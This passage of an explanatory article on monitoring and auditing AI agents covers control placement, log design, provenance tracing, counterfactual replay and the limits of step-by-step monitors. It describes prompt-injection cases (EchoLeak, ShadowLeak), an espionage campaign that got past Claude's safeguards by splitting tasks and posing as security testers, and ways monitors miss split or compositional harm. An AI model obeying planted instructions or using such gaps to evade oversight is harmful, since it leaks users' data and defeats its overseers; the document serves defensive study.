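| A control in the kernel | 13 |

The counts exclude paths where the result depends on the installation, for example on whether a second agent shares the first one's harness. They measure paths rather than actions, so a control with a low count may still catch most of what an agent does. For example, if the office assistant could act only through tool servers reached over HTTP, the simplest gateway could check all five of its calls.

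The designs outside the kernel all miss the same five paths, one of which is a program that keeps running after its call ends. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system therefore gives a company more detail about the calls it already checks, but doesn't cover any more paths. The kernel design covers much more but has the least information about each action. The only path it definitely misses is the tool that works only in the harness's memory, and the harness can check that tool.

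guardscope tests these expectations in two stages. In the static stage, it analyses a control's source code and predicts which of the 15 paths the control can check, citing evidence from particular files. In the measured stage, it runs 15 fixed actions through a working installation. It replays them from a script, without a language model, so that every run is the same. Before measuring, it submits an action that the control's policy forbids and continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Otherwise, a control that had not finished starting up would seem to have missed everything.

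Tracee, an eBPF sensor, records kernel activity throughout each run. Toyoda and colleagues use this record as the ground truth and verify the control's own log against it. An action counts as checked if it crosses the control, prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and bypassed if neither happens. When a control reports that it denied an action, guardscope checks that the kernel record contains no trace of the action taking effect.

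Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs with a harness called Pi, using Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the main gateway and ActPlane as the kernel control. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials directly. The harness's permission system and the gateway together checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane checked none of the tool calls but seven of the other eight actions, and it stopped one of those seven. A company that used both setups could have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

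ActPlane's result is well below what the table suggests for a kernel control. A kernel control can check an action only if it has a hook (a point where it intercepts events) for that kind of action, and ActPlane had no suitable hooks for the tool calls or for one of the network actions. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried. Such practical difficulties may help explain why gateways were the largest group among the existing products the researchers classified, and why ActPlane was the only policy control in the kernel.

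The measurements agree with the predictions, but the 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths. The predictions for the other 11 rest on reasoning that no one has yet tested. The list of paths came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, so it may be incomplete. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control. A control with a badly written policy could check the office assistant's mail and still let it through.

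### What a useful record contains

The office assistant's log had a time, a description and a result for each call. An investigator would need more than that. A useful record of call 5 would have eight fields:

| Field | Entry for call 5 |
|---|---|
| Acting identity | The office assistant's account and the number of this run |
| Principal | The employee who asked for the summary, acting for the company |
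| Request identifier | A reference to the full text of the request |
| Arguments | The agency's address, the subject line and the attachments |
| Data touched | The refund spreadsheet, labelled as containing bank details |
| Permission decision | Allowed under the account's standing permissions, with no human approval |
| Result | The mail has gone |
| Time | 09:14:44 |

A monitor can use the request identifier to look up the employee's exact words, which may settle whether the task included refunds. The permission decision shows whether a person approved the call or it only passed the account's access check.

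Existing agent logs often lack fields such as approvals and times. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment that replayed existing logs through a monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the monitor raised alerts on 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia argue that a log of tool calls is too narrow, even with well-chosen fields, because the harness also changes the model's input. During a long run, for example, the harness may replace older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out the employee's instruction to keep bank details inside the company, the agent may later send them out, and a log of tool calls will not contain the cause. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording each time information moves between the model's input, the run's history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside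 world.

The test used 240 runs, half of them with a deliberately introduced fault, such as a lost instruction or an approval that the agent used twice.

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| A standard format for tracing AI software | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Full record of information moving | 98.3% | 0% |

In 98.3% of the faulty runs, the full record led back to the exact step that caused the fault. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults with these movements in mind, so this is not a detection rate to expect in practice. The more useful result is that the rate fell to 48.3% without the fields that link each piece of information to its source.

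Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand records would need about half a megabyte, plus the full texts they refer to.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write files could alter a log stored with them. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, might delete its log without intending to hide anything. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness keep the log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. The harness also writes the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

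To make tampering detectable, the harness can chain the records with a hash function H, which computes a short fingerprint of any data. Record number n, written rₙ, gets the fingerprint

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing the record of call 4 would alter its fingerprint and every later one. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole store could defeat the chain by changing a record and recomputing every fingerprint after it, unless the company signs the fingerprints or keeps copies elsewhere. A compromised harness could also write false records that form a valid chain. The chain can't reveal an action that no one recorded, which is why guardscope's comparison with a separate kernel record is valuable.

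### The cost to privacy

A thorough log collects sensitive material. If the company stored the full result of call 4, it would copy customers' bank details into the log, where security staff who aren't allowed to open the spreadsheet might read them. Requests can be just as private, for example when an employee asks for help with a letter about a medical absence. A tool like AgentSight, which copies the harness's messages to the model in readable form, would capture both.

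Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers in the log with keyed hashes, which are fingerprints computed with a secret key. The same identifier always produces the same fingerprint, so an investigator can tell that two records concern the same item without learning what it is. The key prevents anyone who lacks it from guessing account numbers and comparing their fingerprints with those in the log. The full text of arguments and messages goes into an encrypted or access-controlled store. For call 5, a label such as "contains bank details" would give a monitor good reason to raise an alert without exposing any account numbers.

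This does not work for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they work from screenshots and an auditor needs the actual image. The company can crop the image or black out personal details, but doing so may remove evidence. Shah and Kathrotia also want to keep the history behind anything in an agent's long-term memory for as long as that memory exists, which conflicts with deleting personal data promptly.

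### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on logs and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Some qualify because of their use, such as screening job applicants (Annex III), and others because they are part of products covered by EU safety laws (Annex I). An assistant that summarises complaints would probably not qualify.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. Under the *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Its design must let them detect anomalies, override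 its output and stop it safely, and must help them stay aware that they may be tempted to trust it too much.

Organisations that use these systems also have duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act's text, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, sets the same minimum for companies that provide the systems.

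None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

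The level of detail required in an agent's log is therefore unsettled. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a Commission-hosted forum, argues that oversight of an agent requires a recorded decision for every consequential action. The post is not official guidance, and it promotes a tool for recording these decisions. Commenter Remy Wehrung objected that permanent supervision of every step could become excessive, and noted that regulators do not review every keystroke of bank employees. Henri Sirkkavaara replied that banks do score every transaction automatically and pass only a small fraction to people.

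Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", but it does not require a record of every action. Much of an agent's risk lies in its tool calls, however, and a log without them could hardly be used to identify the situations the article covers.

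## Tracing an action back to its request

With a good log, the company can look up the mail the office assistant sent at 09:14:44 and the request that started the run. It still has to work out how the request led to the mail. If the employee's wording sent the assistant to the refund spreadsheet, the company might explain to staff how to word a request. If a sentence in a complaint did, the company would want to know who wrote the complaint.

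### Four kinds of link

An investigator can connect a request to a later action through the account that acted, the time, an identifier that both records share, or the data that passed between them.

The mail came from the assistant's account, so the sender had the account's credential. But if forty employees use the assistant, all their requests go through the same account, so the account alone can't identify which request led to the mail.

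Closeness in time narrows the search for the request behind an action, but a busy computer is always doing something else at the same moment. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) describes a staged attack in which a user clicked a link in a phishing email and downloaded a malicious program. The web connection closest in time to the creation of the program's file was to Google. The browser was active on 21 harmless connections between the visit to the malicious page and the writing of the file.

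A trace identifier is a number that the harness creates when a request arrives and attaches to every call in the run. It proves that the mail belonged to the run the employee started, but it doesn't show which input led the assistant to the spreadsheet, because the mail would carry the same identifier in every case.

Data flow links two calls when content from one appears in the other. The bank details in the attachment match those the assistant read at call 4, which is strong evidence of where they came from. Such matches are harder to find with agents than with ordinary programs, because a model often rewords what it reads. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) therefore compares meanings as well as exact words. The paper also notes that an input can influence an agent's action even if none of its content appears in the result. If a complaint had included an instruction to attach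 refund files to every summary, the mail would contain the spreadsheet but perhaps none of the complaint's text.

### Testing for a cause

None of these links establishes that an input caused an action. For that, the investigator needs a counterfactual: would the action have happened without this input? A model's choices are partly random, so the answer is a difference between two probabilities:

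effect = P(action, with the input as it was) − P(action, with the input removed or replaced)

If the company suspects one complaint, it would restore a copy of its systems to their state just before the assistant read the complaint, replace the complaint with a neutral one, and let the assistant continue, using a dummy mail server so that nothing leaves the company. It might do this twenty times, then another twenty with the original complaint. If the spreadsheet went out in 18 of the runs with the original complaint and 1 of the runs with the neutral one, the complaint was almost certainly a cause. If the counts were 18 and 17, the company should look for another cause.

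Reading the finished trace is quicker, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that a reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it.

The unchanged reruns are necessary because an agent may behave differently the second time even if nothing is changed. Canale and Soulis (2026) call these reruns a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They asked 13 AI models to find and correct the decisive mistake in 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop. Each model replaced one action, and the original agent then continued from there five times. The model's score was the agent's success rate in these continuations minus its success rate in five reruns that kept the original action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and 5 of the 62 runs were not repaired by any model. A successful repair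 shows that a different action at that point would have helped, but the original cause may lie earlier.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lists five options for an investigator: resample the agent's decision without changing anything else, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap the model.

It is hard to restore an earlier state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored runs differed from the live run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Once the researchers also saved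 the generator's position, every restored run matched the live one.

A result of zero doesn't clear an input either. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves this with a small model of a run. An early step a₁ is 0 or 1. A later step a₃ copies it 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is

y = ½a₁ + ½a₃

Suppose a₁ was 1 and the later step did the opposite, so a₃ was 0 and y was ½. If the investigator changes a₁ to 0 and replays the run with the same random draws, a₃ becomes 1 and y is still ½. The replay shows no effect because the early step affects the outcome by two routes that cancel out. This happens in about one run in ten. Exact cancellation requires two equally strong routes, so it should be rare in practice, but partial cancellation could still make an important input look minor.

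Asking the assistant why it attached the spreadsheet would take much less computation, but *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a manipulated model can invent a justification. The paper's guard instead runs a counterfactual test during operation. Before each tool call, it repeats the agent's decision with outside content rewritten to keep the facts but weaken any commands. It keeps the earlier steps fixed so that the repeat does not take a different path. If the repeat produces no similar call, the guard treats the original call as the probable result of an injection. No fixed attack succeeded in the paper's tests, which used about twice as much model text as running the agents without the guard. Attacks tuned against the guard succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 as the agent.

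### Tracing the office assistant's mail

The company must set up tracing before anything goes wrong. When the employee's request arrives, the harness creates a trace identifier and attaches it to every call. If the assistant delegates part of the task to a second agent (a sub-agent), the harness passes on the identifier and the number of the delegating call, so that the company can trace the sub-agent's calls back to the same request.

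From these records, the company can build a provenance graph, a map of what influenced what. For ordinary computers, as Ghosh, Klair and colleagues (2026) explain in *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation*, its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are interactions such as reading and writing. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a version for agents, with a node for the user's request and one for each tool call. An edge connects two nodes if the first supplied a value that the second used as an argument. The office assistant's graph might have these edges:

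| From | To | What passed between them |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Call 1 | The week to cover |
| Call 1 | Call 2 | The names of 14 customers |
| Call 3 | Call 4 | The name of the refund spreadsheet |
| Request | Call 5 | The agency's address |
| Calls 1 and 2 | Call 5 | Material for the summary |
| Call 4 | Call 5 | The attached spreadsheet |

The investigator starts at the suspicious action and follows the edges in reverse. King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* introduced a tool that does this for break-ins, finding the files and processes that could have affected a suspicious file or process. The address in call 5 leads directly back to the request. The attachment leads back to call 4 and then to the list of files from call 3, where the path ends because the assistant wrote its own search terms.

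The employee therefore never named the spreadsheet, but the request could still have influenced the choice, as could everything else in the model's input by then. The investigator adds these inputs to the graph as possible influences and tests the most likely ones by replay.

Suppose the replays point to a complaint containing a request for refund records to accompany any summary. The investigator then traces forward from that complaint to everything else it affected, such as other employees' runs that read the same queue. Tracing forward from the spreadsheet would find any copies the assistant had saved.

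In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues combined backward and forward tracing across several machines. In a test that produced 1.6 million events, they released a worm among four web servers that were also handling ordinary traffic. Starting from an alert on one server, their tool followed the worm back to the server where it had entered and then forward to the other two. The method works only on machines under the investigator's control, so in the office example it would stop at the agency's mail server, and the company would have to ask the agency who had opened the file.

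### Where the links break

When programs share a credential, the identity recorded in a log isn't enough to trace an action back to its request. If the assistant and a nightly billing program use the same key for the mail system, no one can tell from the mail system's log which of them acted. Giving each run its own short-lived credential solves this.

An agent's memory can let one session influence another. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and includes it in an operations report that a user requests on the fourth. Each session looks ordinary by itself, and the second session's trace identifier leads only to the request for the report. The researchers' tool saves each memory with a label for its source. Across 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the information flows, and 92.1% of its findings were correct, but the researchers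 had designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow the tool is built to detect.

Many agents save short, model-written notes instead of the original text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that content from an untrusted outsider can enter memory this way and shape a tool call in a later task. It proposes storing the source with each note and checking it whenever the note supplies an argument for a tool call. The agent could still use the note as background, but the note alone could not authorise a purchase. The loss of sources seems to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use.

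Compaction (replacing older messages with a summary) can remove the evidence from the model's input altogether. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. Compaction also makes it harder to tell which message led to a call, because a call that relies on a summary of thirty messages is linked to all thirty.

The trace breaks when one agent hands work to another without passing on the identifier. For example, an agent might leave a task in a shared file, where a second agent finds it and starts a new run with a new identifier. The trace can also break when work moves to another company's machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration in which an email got ChatGPT's research agent to send out data from a user's inbox. The agent sent the data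 from the service's own servers, so the user's employer might have had no record of it.

Logs sometimes omit the events needed to trace an action. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the security centre of a large internet company, found missing log entries in 11.4% of cases. The SherAgent tool uses a language model to infer the missing links from clues such as file names, and marks those links as potential. However, a model can produce a convincing account of an attack that the evidence does not support. The researchers selected 25 cases that no one could solve from the logs and that the company's earlier language-model tool had wrongly reported as solved. In three new attempts, the earlier tool reported 17 to 22 of them as solved, while SherAgent reported 2 or 3.

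### Dependency explosion

In Lee and colleagues' example, the user kept a browser and a mail program open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. Tracing backward from the malicious file led to the browser, but any of its 225 connections could have been the source. Similarly, any of the emails could have contained the link.

In this problem, called dependency explosion, every output of a long-running program appears to depend on every input before it. Lee and colleagues reduced it by splitting each program's activity into units, such as the handling of one email or one web page, and recording when one unit passed data to another. The graph for this attack shrank from 354 edges to 23 and still included the phishing email. The extra recording slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

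AI agents are especially prone to dependency explosion because anything in the model's input can affect its next call. If an assistant read 500 messages in one long run and then sent 40 emails, each email could depend on any of the messages, giving 20,000 possible links. Starting a new run for each request reduces the number of possible links, much as the units do. Agent-Sentry's edges also help because they include only values that the agent used as arguments, but they miss inputs that influenced a decision without supplying a value.

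Another remedy is to follow only the most promising leads, as SherAgent does by selecting up to three at each step. The company has used it on 53,849 alerts, and in a sample of 980, human reviewers judged more than 96% of its investigations successful. These were attacks on ordinary computers, most with 3 to 10 steps, so AI agents' actions may be harder to trace. King and colleagues also warn that any such filter can hide an important event.

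### Recording how information moves

The full record Shah and Kathrotia proposed in November 2026 covers eight kinds of transfer: reading a tool's result, assembling the model's input, compaction, writing to memory, merging memories, taking an action, rolling back to an earlier state, and delegating to a sub-agent. Every record has the same six groups of fields.

| Fields | Main controls they support |
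|---|---|
| Type of transfer, step, session, time, and the previous record's fingerprint | Detecting tampering; checking the order and timing of events |
| Who acted, for which principal, with what permissions and approvals, and how often each approval has served | Limiting access to what the task needs; stopping reuse of an approval |
| Inputs, labelled by trustworthiness and sensitivity | Keeping untrusted text from steering actions |
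| Outputs, with the same labels and a pointer to the full text | Keeping sensitive data from leaving; tracing faults to their source |
| Checks and their results, and the user's constraints still in force | Alerts when a constraint disappears or the agent neglects a duty |
| Identifiers for saved copies of files, history and memory, and for the model server's temporary data | Complete recovery after a fault |

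The count of approvals is included because an agent may retry a step or resume after a crash, and so carry out an action twice with one approval. The last group covers the case where, after a rollback, the model's server still holds temporary data from messages that the harness has removed. In an experiment Shah and Kathrotia cite, this data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

They illustrate the records with an agent that reads a web page containing a planted instruction, saves part of the page to memory and takes a prohibited action in a later session. An auditor can follow the labels from the action back to the memory and then to the page. In their fault test, the share of faults traced to the exact step fell from 98.3% to 65.0% without the approval and temporary-data fields, and to 83.3% without the fields that compare text before and after a rewrite.

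Such records greatly improve the graph, but most of its links still show only possible influences. If forty pieces of text were in the model's input when it sent an email, the record can list all forty but not identify which one mattered. *Agent libOS* (2026), which presents another recording system, does not claim that its links explain why a model made a decision. An investigator still needs replays to find that out, but the records narrow down what to test.

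### EchoLeak: a trigger and an instruction

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and send confidential information out of the company, without the employee clicking on anything.

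Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. There is no evidence that anyone used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Identity, time and the trace identifier would all have pointed to the employee. Copilot was using the employee's access, the leak followed the employee's question, and any trace identifier would have belonged to that question. Tracing the data flow would have led from the leaked text to internal documents that the employee was allowed to read. Copilot's answer did not show that the email had influenced it, so an investigator would have needed a record of everything Copilot retrieved.

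A counterfactual test would identify both the email and the employee's question as causes of the leak. Copilot would have answered the question and leaked nothing if the email had not been there, and it would not have retrieved the email at that moment if the employee had not asked. The question triggered the leak and the email supplied the instruction, but the test alone cannot show who was responsible. An investigator can determine that from what each person had the authority to do. The employee was entitled to ask the question, but asking it did not authorise Copilot to send documents to a stranger. The email's sender had no authority over Copilot.

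Treating every outside influence as an attack would also be wrong. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. The agent looks up Alice's account number, which determines where the money goes, but the user chose Alice. The researchers built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one value changed, from the user to a legitimate tool. They measured outside influence with a score of a kind some guards use, and it moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, it moved further than when they replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

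AttriGuard also did poorly on these cases, blocking 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that may be due to chance. The cases were designed to be hard to tell apart, which may be why the results are so much worse than in AttriGuard's own tests. A company that measures outside influence would do better to respond to a high score by comparing the action with the request than by blocking the action on the score alone.

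## Why harmless steps can add up to harm

Tracing starts from an action that someone already suspects. In the office assistant's run, that action is easy to find, because call 5 attaches a refund spreadsheet to an email to another firm. But suppose the assistant had copied the customers' bank details into an appendix to its summary, saved the summary on the shared drive and emailed it to the agency. Staff open spreadsheets, save documents and email summaries every day, and the employee had asked for a summary for the agency. A reviewer who looked at the calls one at a time might approve them all, even though together they send the bank details outside the company.

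### How steps combine

In that version of the run, the agent reads private data and later sends it out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns about agents that have access to private data, read text from outsiders and can send information out. An outsider can plant an instruction in that text that makes the agent send them the data. The office assistant has all three features, since customers write the complaints it reads. An accidental leak requires only access to private data and a way to send it out. Willison recommends not combining all three features in one agent, which means restricting its permissions rather than monitoring it.

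Small disclosures can also accumulate. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a company where one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart. None of the agents holds that information. In tests with 119 scenarios, when the other agents had no special defence, a questioning agent obtained the sensitive fact in over 60% of the cases that involved one. The researchers gave it a correct plan of what to ask, so a real snooper would probably do worse.

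Limiting what each agent may reveal does not solve this. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that every agent in a chain can stay within its own limit while the chain as a whole reveals considerably more. Leaks can also happen without a slow build-up. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed conversations between agents and found that most first disclosures came early. Of 86 first disclosures through tools, 55 fell in the earliest interval after the start, so a monitor that waited for a gradual build-up would have acted too late.

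One step can also make a later step possible. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a planted instruction that makes a coding agent change a setting and then run a command that its monitor would otherwise deny. The office assistant could do something similar by adding the agency to a list of approved recipients before sending it the spreadsheet. If the assistant sent the spreadsheet first, the mail system would block the email.

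Finally, someone can split a harmful goal across several requests, sessions or agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this as dividing a goal h into requests q₁, …, qₖ that together achieve h, although no single qᵢ does.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had split up their work in this way. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

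The attackers had built a system that divided the campaign into small technical tasks and gave them to separate sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers' software, rather than the model, tracked the campaign's progress and combined the results from many sessions. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as which data to take, but Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

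Besides splitting up the work, the operators deceived Claude by posing as employees of security firms and saying it was helping with defensive tests. Looking for weaknesses in a network is ordinary work if the network's owner has agreed to it, so the false role may have mattered as much as the splitting. Anthropic's account does not separate their effects. The sustained activity eventually led to the campaign's detection, which is some evidence that a pattern across many tasks can reveal what a check on each task misses. By then, however, the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

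### How much a single step reveals

Harm that builds up over several steps is not always hidden from someone who examines them separately. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, reserve the term "compositional" for privacy harm that meets three conditions:

- Each step is lawful by itself.
- The harm would not have happened without every one of the steps.
- The chain as a whole carries information out of the setting where a person shared it, against the norms of that setting, and this has a real effect on that person.

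They contrast this with harm where each step adds a visible risk. For example, two systems with weak security are riskier than one, but a reviewer of either system could find its weakness.

KC and colleagues' main example is a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets survivors withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot about fearing that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot remembers the earlier conversation and drafts answers that leave out the cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the survivor as a higher risk. KC and colleagues argue that a reviewer who looked at any one step would be right to find nothing wrong with it.

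The office assistant's original run doesn't meet this strict standard, because a reviewer who knew what was in the spreadsheet would object to call 5 alone. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, use a broader notion, which they call safety drift. Let τ be a trace with actions a₁, …, a_T. Safety drift occurs when

safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every step t, yet τ violates a safety property.

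A trace can be unsafe as a whole even when every action in it is safe in its immediate context. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads customers' emails, saves what it finds to a working file and sends the summary through an outside email service. The message contains raw customer data as well as the summary.

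Whether a trace counts as safety drift depends on how much the immediate context includes. If a monitor is given only the proposed call, the last step looks like the email that the user requested, and the trace can count as drift. If the monitor is also given everything the agent has read so far, it may flag the last step as an unsafe leak, in which case the trace is by definition not drift.

### The argument against step monitors

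*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, singles out leaks that emerge from a combination of responses as the kind that controls on single steps address least. Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that a step monitor, which judges each action separately, cannot detect safety drift at all. Their argument is brief, but it needs four premises:

1. A step monitor bases its verdict on the proposed action and its immediate context.
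2. Every action in the harmful run also occurs, in the same immediate context, in runs that do no harm.
3. A monitor that receives the same information twice reaches the same verdict, or at least blocks the action equally often.
4. Blocking these actions wherever they occur would stop too much ordinary work.

If all four hold, the monitor has to let the harmful run through.

The second premise is the most doubtful. It fails for the original call 5, because few harmless runs mail a file of bank details to an outside agency. It holds for the altered run if the monitor reads only the recipient and the attachment's name, but not if it also reads the summary. A monitor that sees each action in more detail can therefore catch some leaks without any history. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what is at stake. A bank, for example, might be willing to check every outgoing attachment by hand.

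Dhodapkar and Pishori's own results are also less absolute than the argument. They collected runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku, judge each step in 72 of these runs without seeing the earlier steps. Haiku caught 20 of the 38 runs labelled as violations (52.6%), but also flagged 13 of the 34 labelled safe (38.2%). It may have been right not to flag some of the violations it missed, because the labels came mainly from which tools and files the agent had used. An email sent after the agent had read sensitive data could count as a leak even if the agent had removed that data from the message.

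### What if the monitor reads the history?

One objection is that a monitor can read earlier steps along with the current action, which removes the first premise. This objection is sound, within limits. A monitor that knew the assistant had opened the refund spreadsheet would have good reason to check the contents of the summary before the mail went out.

But a monitor can have the history and still use it poorly. When Dhodapkar and Pishori also showed Claude Haiku the three most recent actions, it caught two more violations but wrongly flagged three more safe runs. Those differences are too small to establish much, and three steps is a short history for runs that averaged about eight. Their own monitor, which keeps a running record of the most sensitive data and most powerful tools an agent has used, did far better.

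Even with the full history, it can be hard to tell when a split task becomes harmful. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one of their traces, an agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come after it had sent the data. All 17 monitor configurations they tested were poor at placing their first alert inside the window for split goals, even though some were good at telling harmful traces from harmless ones.

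A history also helps only if it contains the relevant steps. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service's records can look the same whether one person combines the answers to several requests or unrelated people each use one answer. The company's own assistants are easier to monitor in this respect because the company can link runs through the employee or the task.

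A harder problem is that no monitor can detect violations of some rules from a single run, even with a complete record of it.

### Trace properties and hyperproperties

A trace property is a condition that each run meets or fails by itself. For example, "never send bank details outside the company" is a trace property because a single run that sends them is enough to violate it. Formally, a trace property is the set of traces that meet the condition.

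A hyperproperty is a condition on a set of runs taken together, or formally, a set of sets of traces. Suppose an agent screens job applications and the company requires that an applicant's sex make no difference to the result. An auditor could not tell from one rejection whether the agent had followed the rule, and would have to compare it with the result for an application that is identical except for the applicant's sex. Computer scientists call a rule a 2-safety hyperproperty when every violation shows up in some pair of finite runs.

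Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this distinction to what a user has authorised an agent to disclose. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when they are free or busy, but not why. Now compare two possible weeks:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Free and busy slots | The same slots are free | The same slots are free |
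| Private reason for a busy slot | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Either offer is acceptable by itself, because both slots are free. But the assistant chooses between them based on why the other slot is busy, and it had no authority to reveal that reason. A colleague who knew this pattern could infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

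Pandey and colleagues write the rule that the assistant breaks as a condition on a set of runs S. For all runs t and t′ in S:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive input, and hi(t) is the sensitive information the agent can read. D selects the part of hi(t) that the agent may use for that purpose, in this case whether each slot is free. obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only its policy-relevant features, such as the slots offered and the recipient. If two runs match in everything the agent may use, they must also match in what it discloses.

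### Why a single run is never enough

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violation of this rule. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Take any run t and consider the set that contains only t.
2. The only comparison available in this set is between t and itself.
3. A run always discloses the same thing as itself, so the set satisfies the rule.
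4. An alarm about t alone would therefore be a false alarm.
5. The same holds for every run, so a monitor without false alarms never raises an alarm and detects nothing.

The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor reaches its verdicts, so a more capable model would not escape the result.

A sceptic may feel that the result depends entirely on the definition. In run B, the interview did influence the assistant's choice, so an alarm about that run seems more like a success than a false alarm. It counts as false in the proof only because no single run can break the rule on its own.

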